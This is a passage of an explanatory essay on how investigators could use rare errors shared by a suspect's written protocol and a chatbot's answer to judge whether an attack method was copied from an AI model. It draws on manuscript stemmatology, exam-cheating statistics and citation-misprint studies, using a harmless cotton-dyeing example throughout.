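# Shared errors as evidence that an attacker's method was copied from an AI model

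## What a shared mistake could tell investigators after an attack

After a chemical or biological attack, investigators may find a written method among a suspect's belongings and want to know where the suspect got it. Libraries, websites, other people and AI chatbots are all possible sources. The correct steps of the method give little help in choosing between them, because every competent source contains roughly the same ones. A strange mistake may be more useful. If the notes contain an error that hardly anyone makes, and an AI model makes the same error, then copying from the model becomes one candidate explanation. (Map-makers who plant false streets to expose copyists rely on the same reasoning.)

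As a harmless example, suppose police find a notebook with a recipe for dyeing cotton red. The third step calls for two spoonfuls of "Brenvale salt" to fix the colour. No shop stocks it and no company has ever made it. A detective asks a chatbot for a cotton-dyeing recipe, and the answer also includes two spoonfuls of Brenvale salt.

The match between the notebook and the chatbot might be damning. It would be weaker evidence if the notebook's owner and the chatbot both got the name from the same obscure hobby page, if five other chatbots name the same product, or if the detective had to ask four hundred times before the name turned up. Ruling out these possibilities takes measurement.

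A *protocol* is a written step-by-step procedure that includes materials and quantities. A *marker error* is a mistake that appears in both a suspect's protocol and a model's output, and that someone offers as evidence of copying.

### How a model comes to invent a product

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow others. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer requests. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

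*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that defends this randomness, stresses that it is deliberate because it produces varied answers instead of one fixed reply. A setting called temperature controls the amount of variety. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

In the dyer's case, suppose that after "two spoonfuls of" the model gives "Bren" a probability of 0.3, then "vale" 0.6, then "salt" 0.9. The chance of the whole name is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.16, so roughly one user in six would see the invented product's name.

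Real models vary their answers unevenly. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked each of six models 200 times for six random numbers from 1 to 49. There are nearly 14 million possible sets, so 200 truly random picks would contain a repeat only about once in 700 trials. But each model's most common set made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different sets in 200 answers. The wording of the request had a large effect. The most common set from Grok 4.5 made up 8% of its answers to one phrasing, and 72% when the request mentioned a lottery. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which come from different companies, had the same most common set (7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48).

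Żatuchin did not rule out that some servers were replaying stored answers, which would exaggerate the clustering. The test also measured variety rather than error, because a lottery pick cannot be false. The result is still a good reason to distrust a single query, since a detective who has seen only one answer has almost no idea how often the chatbot gives it.

The invented salt is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. First, some facts, such as a particular person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear rarely in the training text, so statistical learning cannot separate the true version from plausible false ones. Second, most tests that developers use to judge their models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model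 that guesses outscores one that abstains.

In one of their examples, from May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai in three attempts. In another, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation.

For an investigator, these demonstrations pull in opposite directions. The lottery favourites come back again and again, but two models share one of them. The dissertation titles differ from model to model, which is what an investigator would want, but the birthdays changed at every attempt, and a mistake like that may never reappear. How much a match is worth depends on three properties:

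- *Distinctiveness* is how rarely the mistake occurs in protocols that do not come from the suspected model.
- *Stability* is the chance that the model makes the mistake again when someone asks in the ways a user might plausibly ask.
- *Retention* is the chance that a user who received the mistake carries it into the method.

All three enter into the likelihood ratio, the number that expresses how strongly a match favours copying over its absence.

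### What investigators have to work with

Residues at a scene show which substances someone used, and purchase records show what someone bought and when. Neither usually identifies the text the person was following, although a browser history full of attempts to buy Brenvale salt might. Notebooks, phones and computers may hold the method itself. The most direct evidence is the *chat log*, the stored record of what a user asked a model and what it answered, which may survive on the user's device or the company's servers.

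Such a record could matter in many cases. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (October 2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), analyses twelve violent plots in which attackers or would-be attackers used chatbots to support their plans. It reports at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

In criminal cases whose details are public, evidence of AI use tends to come from the suspect's own conversations. Levenson's May 2026 CNN report, *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, describes Florida prosecutors quoting a murder suspect's ChatGPT questions in an affidavit, and federal prosecutors doing the same in an arson case over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Lawyers told Levenson that courts treat these records much like Google searches, without the legal privilege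 that covers conversations with a doctor or attorney. The magazine Mother Jones obtained a year of chats by the student accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The student had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages, the last about three minutes before the attack. None of these cases involved chemical or biological weapons, but the evidence in such a case would be of the same kind.

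Even a full log leaves room for argument. Thubron (2026), in *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*, reports that the arson trial ended in a hung jury, with ten of twelve jurors siding with the defence. One juror did not think the logs proved anything. The court scheduled a retrial for October 2026. But those logs mostly concerned the defendant's state of mind. If a log contains a complete protocol, investigators can compare it with the notebook line by line.

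If police have a log in which the chatbot recommends Brenvale salt the day before the notebook entry, they don't need to know how often models invent that name. The shared mistake is useful when the log is missing or can't be found. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, and some users delete their conversations. In other cases a log exists, but nobody knows which account to look under. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI identified the Florida student's account only after the shooting. Before the February 2026 school massacre at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, the company had closed one of the attacker's accounts, but it discovered a second only after the attack.

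Investigators sometimes have little evidence beyond testimony. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* describes a study based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria, several of whom said the group used chatbots for technical information about weapons. In the same report, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman says such groups switch between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. An interview can establish that a group used AI without showing which model supplied a given page of notes.

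### Four claims that are easy to run together

No investigator appears to have publicly traced an attack method to a model through a shared error. The nearest public case comes from computer crime. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a script that a criminal group planned to use to exploit a flaw in a widely used administration tool and get around its two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped the group find and exploit the flaw. Part of its evidence was that the script's comments included a hallucinated score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The rest was stylistic, such as textbook formatting and many tutorial-like comments.

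Google did not name the model. CityNews' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) reports only that it was most likely neither Google's Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The invented score therefore served as a sign of AI authorship in general, since Google did not publicly link it to a mistake that a particular model tends to make.

The case is useful for separating four claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

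1. The text came from some AI model.
2. The text came from this particular model.
3. The text came from this user's own session with the model.
4. The model's help made a difference to the attack.

Google's evidence supports the conclusion that some AI model was involved but does little to identify which one, since it probably excludes only two candidates. An invented product in a notebook would support the same conclusion, to the extent that people seldom make up products and write them down as real. But people do mishear, misremember and miscopy names, so investigators would still need to check for those errors.

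To trace a mistake to a particular model rather than to AI in general, investigators have to give rival models the same request. If the detective had asked Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for lottery numbers, he or she could not have told them apart by their favourite set. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a process for investigating incidents that involve AI systems, cautions that even technical traces from a model's internals are indicators, not automatic proof of cause. Investigators who cannot examine the internals have to work from the model's behaviour or from a stand-in. The paper warns that a regulator who relies on a stand-in cannot independently separate causes in the model from causes in the input.

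The dyer may have picked up the marker error, "Brenvale salt", from a friend and typed it into the question, and the chatbot may have repeated it. The notebook and the chatbot's answer would then match perfectly, even though the chatbot had copied the error from the dyer.

A user's session is even harder to identify, because someone else may have received the recipe from the chatbot and posted it on a forum, where the dyer found it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) make a related point about AI agents (models that act on a user's behalf) in *Who Owns This Agent?*: outside evidence does not identify the company, the session or the account, and the company logs that could identify them do not exist for models that people run on their own machines.

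Where logs exist, investigators could search them for the shared mistake. Suppose that 10,000 people asked the chatbot for a cotton-dyeing recipe last spring. If it writes "Brenvale salt" 16% of the time, about 1,600 sessions contain the name, and finding it in the suspect's session adds little. If it writes the name only once in 5,000 answers, about two sessions contain it, and it would be striking if one of them were the suspect's. A mistake that the model repeats reliably is easier for investigators to reproduce, but more users will have received it.

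The last claim is about *uplift*, the help that an attacker gained beyond what other sources would have given. It involves a comparison with something that never happened, namely the same attacker working without the model. A shared error cannot establish uplift. It is evidence that text passed from one place to another, and the text in question was wrong. A dyer who spent an afternoon hunting for Brenvale salt, gave up, and left out the fixing step may have ended the day with a bucket of pink water and a white shirt. The match would be excellent evidence of copying, and the copying would have set the dyer back. (It would not follow that the model was useless, since the other nine steps might have been sound.)

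AI assistance did not guarantee success in the Google case either. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the attackers' implementation likely interfered with their use of the script. It is not publicly known whether those errors came from the model or the criminals.

Even knowing the whole conversation would not tell investigators how much a chatbot helped an attacker. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, police described the soldier's ChatGPT questions, and the sheriff said the chatbot had helped in building the device. OpenAI answered that its systems provide publicly available information and warn against harmful acts, according to The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT*. Both statements can be true. To work out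 how much the soldier gained, investigators would have to establish what the soldier could have found in a few hours with a search engine, and a mistake shared by the soldier's notes and the chatbot's answers would not show that.

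## Why shared errors show descent: the rule from manuscript studies

Editors of ancient and medieval works have long used mistakes to work out which texts came from which. The author's own copy is usually lost, and the surviving manuscripts are copies of copies that disagree with one another. To decide which wording to trust, editors must first reconstruct the manuscripts' family tree, called a *stemma*.

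Agreement in correct wording does not show how manuscripts are related. If twelve copyists transcribe a sentence accurately, their copies will match no matter who copied from whom. Paolo Chiesa explains in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020) that a correct reading may have reached each manuscript by a separate route, whereas an error probably began in one copy and passed to that copy's descendants. The French classicist Paul Lejay concluded in 1903 that only errors can prove that manuscripts form a family.

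Shared correct wording is even weaker evidence of copying in a protocol than in a manuscript. Two recipes for dyeing cotton may have no common ancestor and still both begin with washing the cloth, because that works.

### Paul Maas's two kinds of error

The vocabulary that editors now use comes from the German classicist Paul Maas, who sketched it on a single page in October 1935. Nobody knew of the page until Ziffer (2021), in *Stemmatologisches*, published it. It was the germ of Maas's *Leitfehler und stemmatische Typen* (1937), an essay on "indicative errors", meaning errors from which an editor can draw conclusions about the family tree. Maas distinguished two kinds:

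- A *conjunctive error* connects two texts. Manuscripts B and C share a mistake that two copyists would be very unlikely to make separately, so B and C belong together against a third manuscript, A.
- A *separative error* rules out a line of descent. Manuscript A contains a mistake that B lacks, and no copyist between A and B could have put it right unaided. B therefore does not descend from A.

In another chapter of Roelli, Paolo Trovato points out that Maas's wording closely resembles that of a 1907 work by the Italian scholar Pio Rajna. Trovato leaves open whether Maas drew on Rajna or both drew on an earlier source, and much the same question arises about the notebook and the chatbot.

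The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* works through a simplified example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas on a treatise about the names of God. Three manuscripts, N, T and S, differ in one word:

- N has *causa quod omnia existentia sint* ("the cause that all existing things are").
- T and S have *causa quod divina existentia sint* ("the cause that divine existing things are").

The editor first decides which word is wrong. The context requires *omnia*, so *divina* is the error. The editor then asks whether two copyists could have independently written *divina* by accident. If that is very unlikely, the error was made once, and T and S both inherited it. The editor can't infer N's relatives from its correct *omnia*, because any careful copyist would have preserved that word.

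At this point the editor knows that T and S are related but not how. The scribe of S may have copied T, the scribe of T may have copied S, or both may have copied a manuscript that no longer exists. All three arrangements would put *divina* in both manuscripts. To choose among them, the editor looks for separative errors, which are mistakes that appear in only one of the two manuscripts and that no scribe could have repaired. Such an error in T shows that S does not come from T, and one in S shows that T does not come from S. If the editor finds both, the only arrangement left is that both scribes copied a lost manuscript.

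The University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* illustrates this last step with two manuscripts of a letter by Seneca. One has *viribus* ("by strength") where the other correctly has *viridis* ("in his prime"). A few words later, the second has *secutus* ("followed") where the first correctly has *executus* ("carried out"). Neither is a copy of the other, unless a scribe along the way guessed the right word.

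A weakness of the Aquinas example is that two copyists could easily have made the same error independently. The word *divina* must appear constantly in a book about the divine names, so a tired copyist could write it out of habit. Maas thought that editors should examine a manuscript's errors as a whole before declaring two manuscripts related, and one *divina* alone would not persuade many of them.

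### What makes an error good evidence

A shared error can be strong evidence of descent only if two people would be unlikely to make it independently, a copyist would find it hard to correct, and it is certainly an error.

Chiesa illustrates the first condition with Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. The manuscripts now in London and Valenciennes both have the senseless *actibus* where a third, in St. Gallen, has *ac talibus* ("and such"). They also share *nimium* ("a lot") in place of the rare word *mimum* ("mime"). Chiesa counts *actibus* as proof of a relationship but not *nimium*, because copyists tend to replace unfamiliar words with common ones that look similar.

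But the condition is hard to apply consistently. All three manuscripts have *fama* or *famam* ("fame") instead of *Fabam*, part of a Roman theatrical expression that medieval copyists would not have understood. Chiesa takes this as a sign of a common ancestor, although the objection to *nimium* seems to apply here too. A gap in the story is more convincing, because every manuscript lacks what seems to be a large piece of text between chapters 7 and 8, and several copyists are unlikely to have skipped the same passage by chance.

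In a dyeing recipe, "tablespoons" for "teaspoons" is like *nimium*, an error anyone might make. "Brenvale salt" looks more like *actibus*, because no two people would invent that name separately. But several chatbots might still produce it independently, just as two companies' models had the same favourite lottery numbers. How often that happens can only be determined by measurement.

The second condition, that the error be hard to correct, matters most when an error is missing. If a scribe could easily have corrected a mistake, its absence from a later copy doesn't show that the copy had a different source. Under Maas's definition, which the University of Antwerp's *error (separative)* quotes, the difficulty depends on what correctors could do in the period between the two manuscripts. An eleventh-century monk who found a word missing might have had no second copy to consult, whereas a dyer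 with a phone can discover in a minute that nobody sells Brenvale salt. Almost any error in a modern protocol can be corrected, so the absence of a chatbot's usual mistake from a notebook seldom shows that the method came from somewhere else.

Even specialists overrate how hard an error is for a copyist to correct. In *Who Bears the Burden of Proof*, Castaldi (2025) re-examined an edition of a medieval commentary on the Gospel of John. The editor had concluded that two related manuscripts did not descend from a Cambridge manuscript because it contained three errors that they lacked. One error was a garbled abbreviation of a name in a famous verse, which the same manuscript gives correctly a few lines earlier. Another was a trivial change of word order. The third supposed error was correct, because the sentence requires the form that the Cambridge manuscript has. Castaldi therefore redrew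 the tree with the Cambridge manuscript as the source of the other two.

That third reading also shows why editors must be certain that an apparent error really is one. If a village shop had sold a real Brenvale salt in the 1950s, the name could have reached both the notebook and the chatbot from truthful sources, and the match would be no more suspicious than their agreement about washing the cloth. Errors are easier to confirm in protocols than in literature, because investigators can check old trade catalogues or ask a dyer, whereas an editor of Seneca often has to judge a word by its sense and style.

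Errors can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Paolo Divizia, whom Trovato discusses, treats the conditions as scales, with most errors somewhere between the extremes. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* reports that some scholars have tried to weight errors differently, but that evaluating them will probably still depend largely on expert judgement.

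### Coincidence

The Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali used the word *polygenesis* in 1934 for the independent origin of the same mistake in unrelated manuscripts. Editors can guard against this problem by counting only errors too strange for two scribes to make independently. That can leave very few errors, and Jacques Froger complained in 1968 that some editors built family trees on a ridiculously small number of them.

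Another reply is to collect many weaker errors. Alberto Vàrvaro argued that a shared series of small slips becomes harder to attribute to chance as it grows longer. Bordalejo and Robinson go further in *Manuscripts with few significant introduced variants*. They compare every word in every manuscript without judging in advance which differences matter, and treat a difference as significant when it belongs to a set of differences that recurs in the same distinctive group of manuscripts.

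Robinson tested the method on *Svipdagsmál*, a pair of Old Norse poems that survive in 46 manuscripts. Outside evidence links fourteen of the manuscripts as originals and copies, so Robinson could check the method against known cases of copying. All but six of the manuscripts fell into five groups. Those six did not fit because they shared at most one or two distinctive readings with any group, few enough to be coincidence.

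The six were unusually careful copies with few changes, so we can't tell from the text whether they represent one line of descent or six separate ones. A notebook without strange mistakes is also inconclusive, because its owner may have copied a correct answer from a chatbot, leaving no error to match.

### Mixed descent

A copyist can work from two manuscripts, so a copy can have more than one parent. Editors call this *contamination*. The University of Helsinki's *Contamination* translates Maas's verdict on it as "there is no remedy against contamination".

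Later scholars were less pessimistic. In 1961 Cesare Segre distinguished two forms of mixing. In the first, a copyist changed from one source to another partway through, so an editor can draw a different tree for each part of the text. A study of Dante's *Commedia* found such changes in more than 15% of the manuscript tradition. In the second, somebody checked a manuscript against another source, and later copies of it took readings from both. Chiesa describes how a clever scribe with two faulty sources can correct each from the other and produce a manuscript that looks like the best of all, although every word in it was copied from those sources.

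Suppose a dyer takes the first five steps of a recipe from a chatbot and the last five from a printed manual. Brenvale salt in step three is then evidence about the source of the first half only. Investigators who compared the recipe as a whole would find a confusing mix of errors, some matching the chatbot's and others the manual's. They would do better to compare it step by step and claim descent only for the steps where they have evidence. If the dyer instead checked the chatbot's whole answer against the manual, the notebook may contain few of the chatbot's mistakes even though most of its text came from the chatbot.

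### The ancestor that nobody has found

Manuscripts are often lost. Among early printed books whose print runs are known, Trovato found losses ranging from 73% of copies to every copy of some popular poems about knights, and he suspects that manuscripts were lost at even higher rates. Editors therefore routinely assume that surviving copies descend from manuscripts no editor has seen.

For a protocol, the missing ancestor would typically be a web page, such as the obscure hobby page that might have given "Brenvale salt" to both the dyer and the chatbot. Such a strange name is unlikely to have been invented twice, but its strangeness does not show which text it came from. If someone has deleted the page, investigators may never learn of it.

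Editors can sometimes detect a lost ancestor through separative errors, as with T and S. The technique assumes that both texts are fixed. A manuscript has the same mistakes it had in 1200, but a chatbot may give a different recipe each time someone asks. If today's answer contains a blunder that the notebook lacks, the dyer may have received an earlier answer without it. Only a mistake that the chatbot makes almost every time could suggest that the notebook's recipe came from elsewhere, and even then the dyer might have corrected the mistake. A stored chat log avoids the problem of changing answers because its text is fixed.

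If investigators do find the page and it has the correct name of the salt, it cannot be the source of "Brenvale". If it has "Brenvale" instead, and is older than both the notebook and the model, the match between the notebook and the chatbot is much weaker evidence that the method was copied from the chatbot.

### Bédier's two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, raised a more general doubt in 1913 and again in 1928. He examined 110 family trees of French texts and found that 105 split into two branches at the top. With three branches, an editor follows the wording that two of them share, but with only two, the editor can choose either wording. Bédier suspected that editors were unconsciously producing the trees that gave them this freedom.

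Part of the answer is that manuscripts disappear. Guidi and Trovato took the known family tree of a sixteenth-century printed book and removed between 10% and 90% of it. When they removed 70% or more, a tree that began with three branches had at least a 60% chance of ending up with two. Critics objected that printed books do not descend the way manuscripts do, and Trovato answered that a model does not have to reproduce every feature of what it represents.

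But Bédier was partly right. Castaldi thinks editors still overrate separative errors in ways that favour two-branched trees. Bédier also argued that the method is circular, because editors need to know what the author wrote to identify errors, and then use those errors to establish what the author wrote.

Both parts of this dispute apply to protocols. When most of the possible sources have vanished, the survivors look more closely related than they are. A detective who has only one notebook and one chatbot will link them by any strange error they share, because there are no other sources to compare. A detective who already suspects the chatbot may also start to count harmless oddities in the notebook as errors once the chatbot produces them too. Deciding what counts as an error before consulting the chatbot would guard against that.

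### Which text came first

Suppose that investigators have ruled out coincidence. "Brenvale salt" in both the notebook and the chatbot's answer still fits at least three family trees:

```
   (1)              (2)                 (3)

 chatbot          notebook            web page
    |                |                /      \
 notebook         chatbot        chatbot   notebook
```

The second tree covers both the dyer who typed the name into the question and one who had posted the recipe online before the model was trained. Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk who edited the Latin Bible, distinguished linking manuscripts from orienting them. Counting agreements can establish that manuscript A stands between B and C in a chain, but not whether the copying ran from B to C, from C to B, or outwards from A.

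Dates can rule out some possibilities. A notebook entry from 2019 cannot come from a chatbot released in 2023. A web page that appeared after the chatbot's release may contain the chatbot's answer, in which case the page and the notebook entry would both come from the chatbot, and the page would not be the entry's source. A text can also be older than the copy that contains it. A late manuscript may preserve an early version, and a page posted last month may reproduce a leaflet from the 1970s.

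The best evidence of the direction of copying is an error that makes sense only if the copyist was looking at a particular document. Castaldi describes three manuscripts of a life of Pope Gregory the Great. The scribe of a manuscript now in Munich left out some words, added them in the bottom margin, and misplaced the mark showing where they belonged. The scribe of a Berlin manuscript inserted the words exactly where the mark pointed, which produced a meaningless string of four verbs, then crossed out the last verb and rewrote it above the line. In a Vatican manuscript, that verb is part of the main text and the grammar is tidier. The misplaced mark explains the garbled Berlin text, which could not have produced the mark, so the copying must have run from Munich to Berlin to the Vatican.

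A dyer copying a recipe into a notebook could make a similar error. If a stored chat shows the recipe as a table, and the notebook lists each ingredient with the quantity from the row below, the notebook almost certainly came from that table or another with the same layout.

Without such a slip, investigators have to combine several errors. Suppose that they have found an old hobby page and compare three details:

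| Detail | Hobby page | Chatbot's answer | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing salt | Brenvale salt | Brenvale salt | Brenvale salt |
| Name of the method | none | "Tarrow method" (invented) | "Tarrow method" |
| Water | three litres | three litres | thirty litres |

All three texts share the salt error, so it does not show which was copied from which. The invented "Tarrow method" appears in the chatbot's text and the notebook but not on the hobby page, so neither can have taken it from there. The notebook's error of thirty litres suggests that the chatbot did not copy the notebook, although a model trained on many recipes might well have corrected the figure. The notebook has both of the chatbot's errors and one of its own, which is the pattern Maas expected of a direct copy. In the simplest family tree, the chatbot's text descends from the hobby page and the notebook descends from the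 chatbot's text.

An undiscovered page with the same text as the chatbot's answer would explain the table equally well. Comparing more errors between the notebook and that answer could not rule it out, because such a page would have passed on the same mistakes.

Shared errors can also suggest the wrong ancestor. A tenth-century manuscript in Florence was the source of only two copies in a group from Tuscany, though it had seemed to be the source of them all. Several of the copies had a strange word, *deconsuetudinaliter*, apparently because the Florence scribe wrote a stray *de* at the end of one line and *consuetudinaliter* at the start of the next. But Castaldi found four places where the Florence manuscript lacks a word and other copies have the right one, which their scribes could not have guessed.

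Castaldi agrees with Maas that the burden of proof in such cases lies with the scholar who denies that one manuscript came from another. That is sensible for editors, who lose little if they set aside an independent manuscript by mistake, but it would be a bad rule in a criminal investigation, where the dyer would have to produce the missing web page.

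## Counting identical mistakes in examinations and citations

An editor who thinks that two scribes could not have made the same mistake independently is usually relying on experience. Examiners have better evidence, because hundreds of students answer the same questions and their answer sheets show how common each mistake is. Researchers who study misprinted references can similarly count how often each misprint appears.

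In 1989 an informant told David Harpp, a chemistry professor at McGill University in Montreal, that two students had boasted of copying in a multiple-choice exam, but would not name them. According to McGill News' *High Tech Cheating* (2005), Harpp developed a program that compared the wrong answers of every pair of students in the class. The program flagged 18 suspects, and *Cheating* (2006) reports that seating charts showed every suspect pair had sat together.

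### Ten identical wrong answers

Bellezza and Bellezza published a way to calculate the odds in the same year. Their *error-similarity analysis*, which Thompson explains in *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989): Error Similarity Analysis*, uses only the questions that both students got wrong. Let N be the number of those questions, and k the number on which the two students chose the same wrong option. P is the chance that two students who miss a question, without copying, choose the same wrong option. The chance of k or more matches is then:

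```
sum, for i = k to N, of   C(N, i) × P^i × (1 − P)^(N − i)
```

C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i questions out of N. The sum runs up to N because the examiner wants the chance of a match at least as striking as the one observed.

Suppose that Robin and Sam both missed the same twelve questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Each question has three wrong options. If students who err pick among the three at random, P is 1/3, and the sum has three terms:

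```
66 × (1/3)^10 × (2/3)^2  +  12 × (1/3)^11 × (2/3)  +  (1/3)^12  ≈  0.0005
```

That is about 1 in 1,800, which would suggest copying by Robin or Sam if students picked wrong options at random, but they don't. Suppose that on each question one tempting option attracts 80% of the students who err, and the other two attract 10% each. P is then 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.66, and the chance of ten or more matches rises to about 1 in 6.

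Even this calculation ignores how tempting the shared wrong options were. P is an average over all three options, so the answer is one in six whether Robin and Sam shared ten tempting mistakes or ten that hardly anyone else made. The measurement specialist Robert Frary criticised error-similarity analysis for the same omission. An examiner can deal with this by treating Robin's answers as fixed and working out how likely Sam was to match them. P is then 0.8 if Robin always chose the tempting option, and 0.1 if Robin always chose one of the unpopular options.

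| Assumption about the wrong options | P | Chance of ten or more matches in twelve |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally popular | 0.33 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Actual popularity, averaged over the options | 0.66 | 1 in 6 |
| Robin chose the tempting option every time | 0.8 | more than 1 in 2 |
| Robin chose an unpopular option every time | 0.1 | 1 in 180 million |

Every row has the same number of identical mistakes, so an examiner needs the popularity figures to tell the cases apart. The examiner should expect two honest students who missed the same ten questions to share ten popular wrong answers, but ten shared unpopular ones are almost impossible to explain by chance.

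(The formula also treats the twelve questions as independent. If one misunderstanding leads a student to the same kind of wrong answer on four questions, those four matches are worth little more than one.)

### Two other ways to count

Frary also objected that error-similarity analysis ignores the questions both students got right and how well each student did overall. James Wollack's *omega* index, from 1997, uses both. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) describes how it works. The examiner fits a statistical model to the answers of everyone who took the exam. For each question, the model gives the chance that a student of a given ability would choose each option. The examiner then takes the suspected source's answers as fixed and adds up the chances that the suspected copier would match them. The total is the number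 of matches expected without copying. Omega is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

*Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams* (Wesolowsky, 2000) presents a closely related index. In one class of 348 students, two gave the same answer to 47 of 50 questions. Given their scores and the difficulty of the questions, Wesolowsky's model predicted about 26 matches, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The pair exceeded the prediction by more than six standard deviations, and the seating plan showed they had sat next to each other.

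Manuscript editors give no weight to agreement in correct readings, whereas these two indices also count matching correct answers. This matters less than it seems to, because matches that are probable under the model add almost nothing to the index, and two strong students are likely to agree on nearly every question. Wesolowsky points out that no statistical method can detect a student who copies a perfect paper.

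Harpp and a colleague, James Hogan, used a much simpler measure. They divided the number of identical wrong answers two students gave by the number of questions the students answered differently. In an example from *How wrong answers point to wrongdoing*, Jack and Jill gave 20 identical wrong answers and differed on 10 questions, so their ratio was 2.0. Harpp regarded any ratio above 1.0 as highly suspicious.

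The ratio is easy to calculate but gives a common mistake as much weight as a rare one. According to McGill University's *Prevent Cheating on Exams*, the university's monitoring program addresses this by leaving out any question on which many students chose the same wrong answer. The university encourages professors to set at least 35 questions so that enough remain.

### How often honest students match

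Such an index can be tested on students who could not have copied from each other. Romero and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of Colombian schoolchildren who had taken national exams in different rooms, using twelve exams in all. They set each index's threshold so that it should flag one honest pair in 1,000. The best version of omega flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 pairs per 1,000, depending on the exam, while one variant of Wesolowsky's index flagged between 1.7 and 2.6. Both were applied to the same answers, so the difference comes from how each index estimates what honest students would do.

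A class of 400 contains 79,800 possible pairs, so an examiner who tested them all at an error rate of one in 1,000 would accuse about 80 honest pairs. Wesolowsky therefore treats a result three standard deviations above expectation as strong evidence against two students if an invigilator has already reported them for odd behaviour. The same result is very weak evidence if a computer picked the two out of all 79,800 pairs, because some honest pair will almost certainly reach it.

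In the case behind *A straightforward graphical/statistical approach to help substantiate cheating on multiple-choice examinations*, three supervisors had each noticed the same two students during the exam, before anyone counted their identical errors. That order mattered because examiners who scan a whole class without such a lead have to demand a far more extreme match. Wesolowsky tested a threshold meant to produce a false accusation in at most one class in 20. In simulated classes of honest students, it did so in fewer than one in 150.

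Harpp and Hogan's ratio did badly in a large population. In 1996, after more than 100 exams, they and a co-author reported that a ratio of about 1.0 or higher was nearly 100% accurate at finding highly suspicious pairs, provided the exam was long and hard enough and the pair shared at least six errors. Nelson (2006), in *Using Selected Indices to Monitor Cheating on Multiple-Choice Exams*, tested the ratio on a 60-question exam taken by more than 3,000 people at many venues. Among almost five million pairs, 40 had a ratio of at least 1.0, but only two of those pairs had taken the exam at the same venue.

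Fewer than one pair in 100,000 reached the cut-off by coincidence, but coincidence accounts for at least 38 of the 40 matches, unless people were copying from one town to another. If a search covers enough pairs, even an extremely rare match can be more likely innocent than not.

Many of Nelson's false alarms involved good students. In one pair, the students had 49 and 54 correct answers, shared six errors and differed on five questions, for a ratio of 1.2. Students like these agree on nearly everything and miss only a few hard questions, where one wrong option may well be especially tempting. Nelson found that ignoring high scorers would remove 24 of the 40 pairs. The most extreme ratios were more reliable. In another exam, two brothers in adjacent seats shared 26 identical errors and differed on a single question.

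Accused students most often reply that their answers are similar because they studied together. This explains the match by a shared source, like the lost web page that might have given "Brenvale salt" to both the dyer and the chatbot. Wesolowsky answers that many students study together and then sit far apart, so if joint study produced suspicious matches, the program should have found many among students in distant seats. In 40 or more classes it found one such pair, about as many as chance would produce. Richmond and Roehner (2015), in *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations*, reached a similar conclusion from British amateur-radio exams, which small groups of candidates take at scattered centres. Candidates from the same centre generally agreed no more than strangers did, although in 2008 three at one centre had almost identical results.

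This reply to the students works only because examiners have data on thousands of pairs who could have studied together but could not have copied. Nobody has comparable data on dyers who read the same hobby page and never used a chatbot.

### Misprints that spread from paper to paper

A scientist who copies a reference from another paper will also copy any misprint in its volume, page or year. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!* (2003), used these copied misprints to estimate how many scientists had read what they cited.

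The main example in Simkin and Roychowdhury's "Read Before You Cite!" is a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. The most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. A four-digit page number can go wrong in roughly 10,000 ways, so if all of them were equally likely, two authors would hardly ever make the same error independently.

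The simplest estimate assumes, generously, that the 45 people who introduced a new misprint had read the paper. The other 151 repeated somebody else's misprint, so they must have copied it. That makes 45 readers out of 196, or 23%.

But a person can also introduce a new misprint while copying. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model of how references spread. Each new author comes across the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability R the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the author adds a fresh misprint with a small probability M. If N is the number of citations, T the number of misprinted ones and D the number of distinct misprints, the model gives:

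```
R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)
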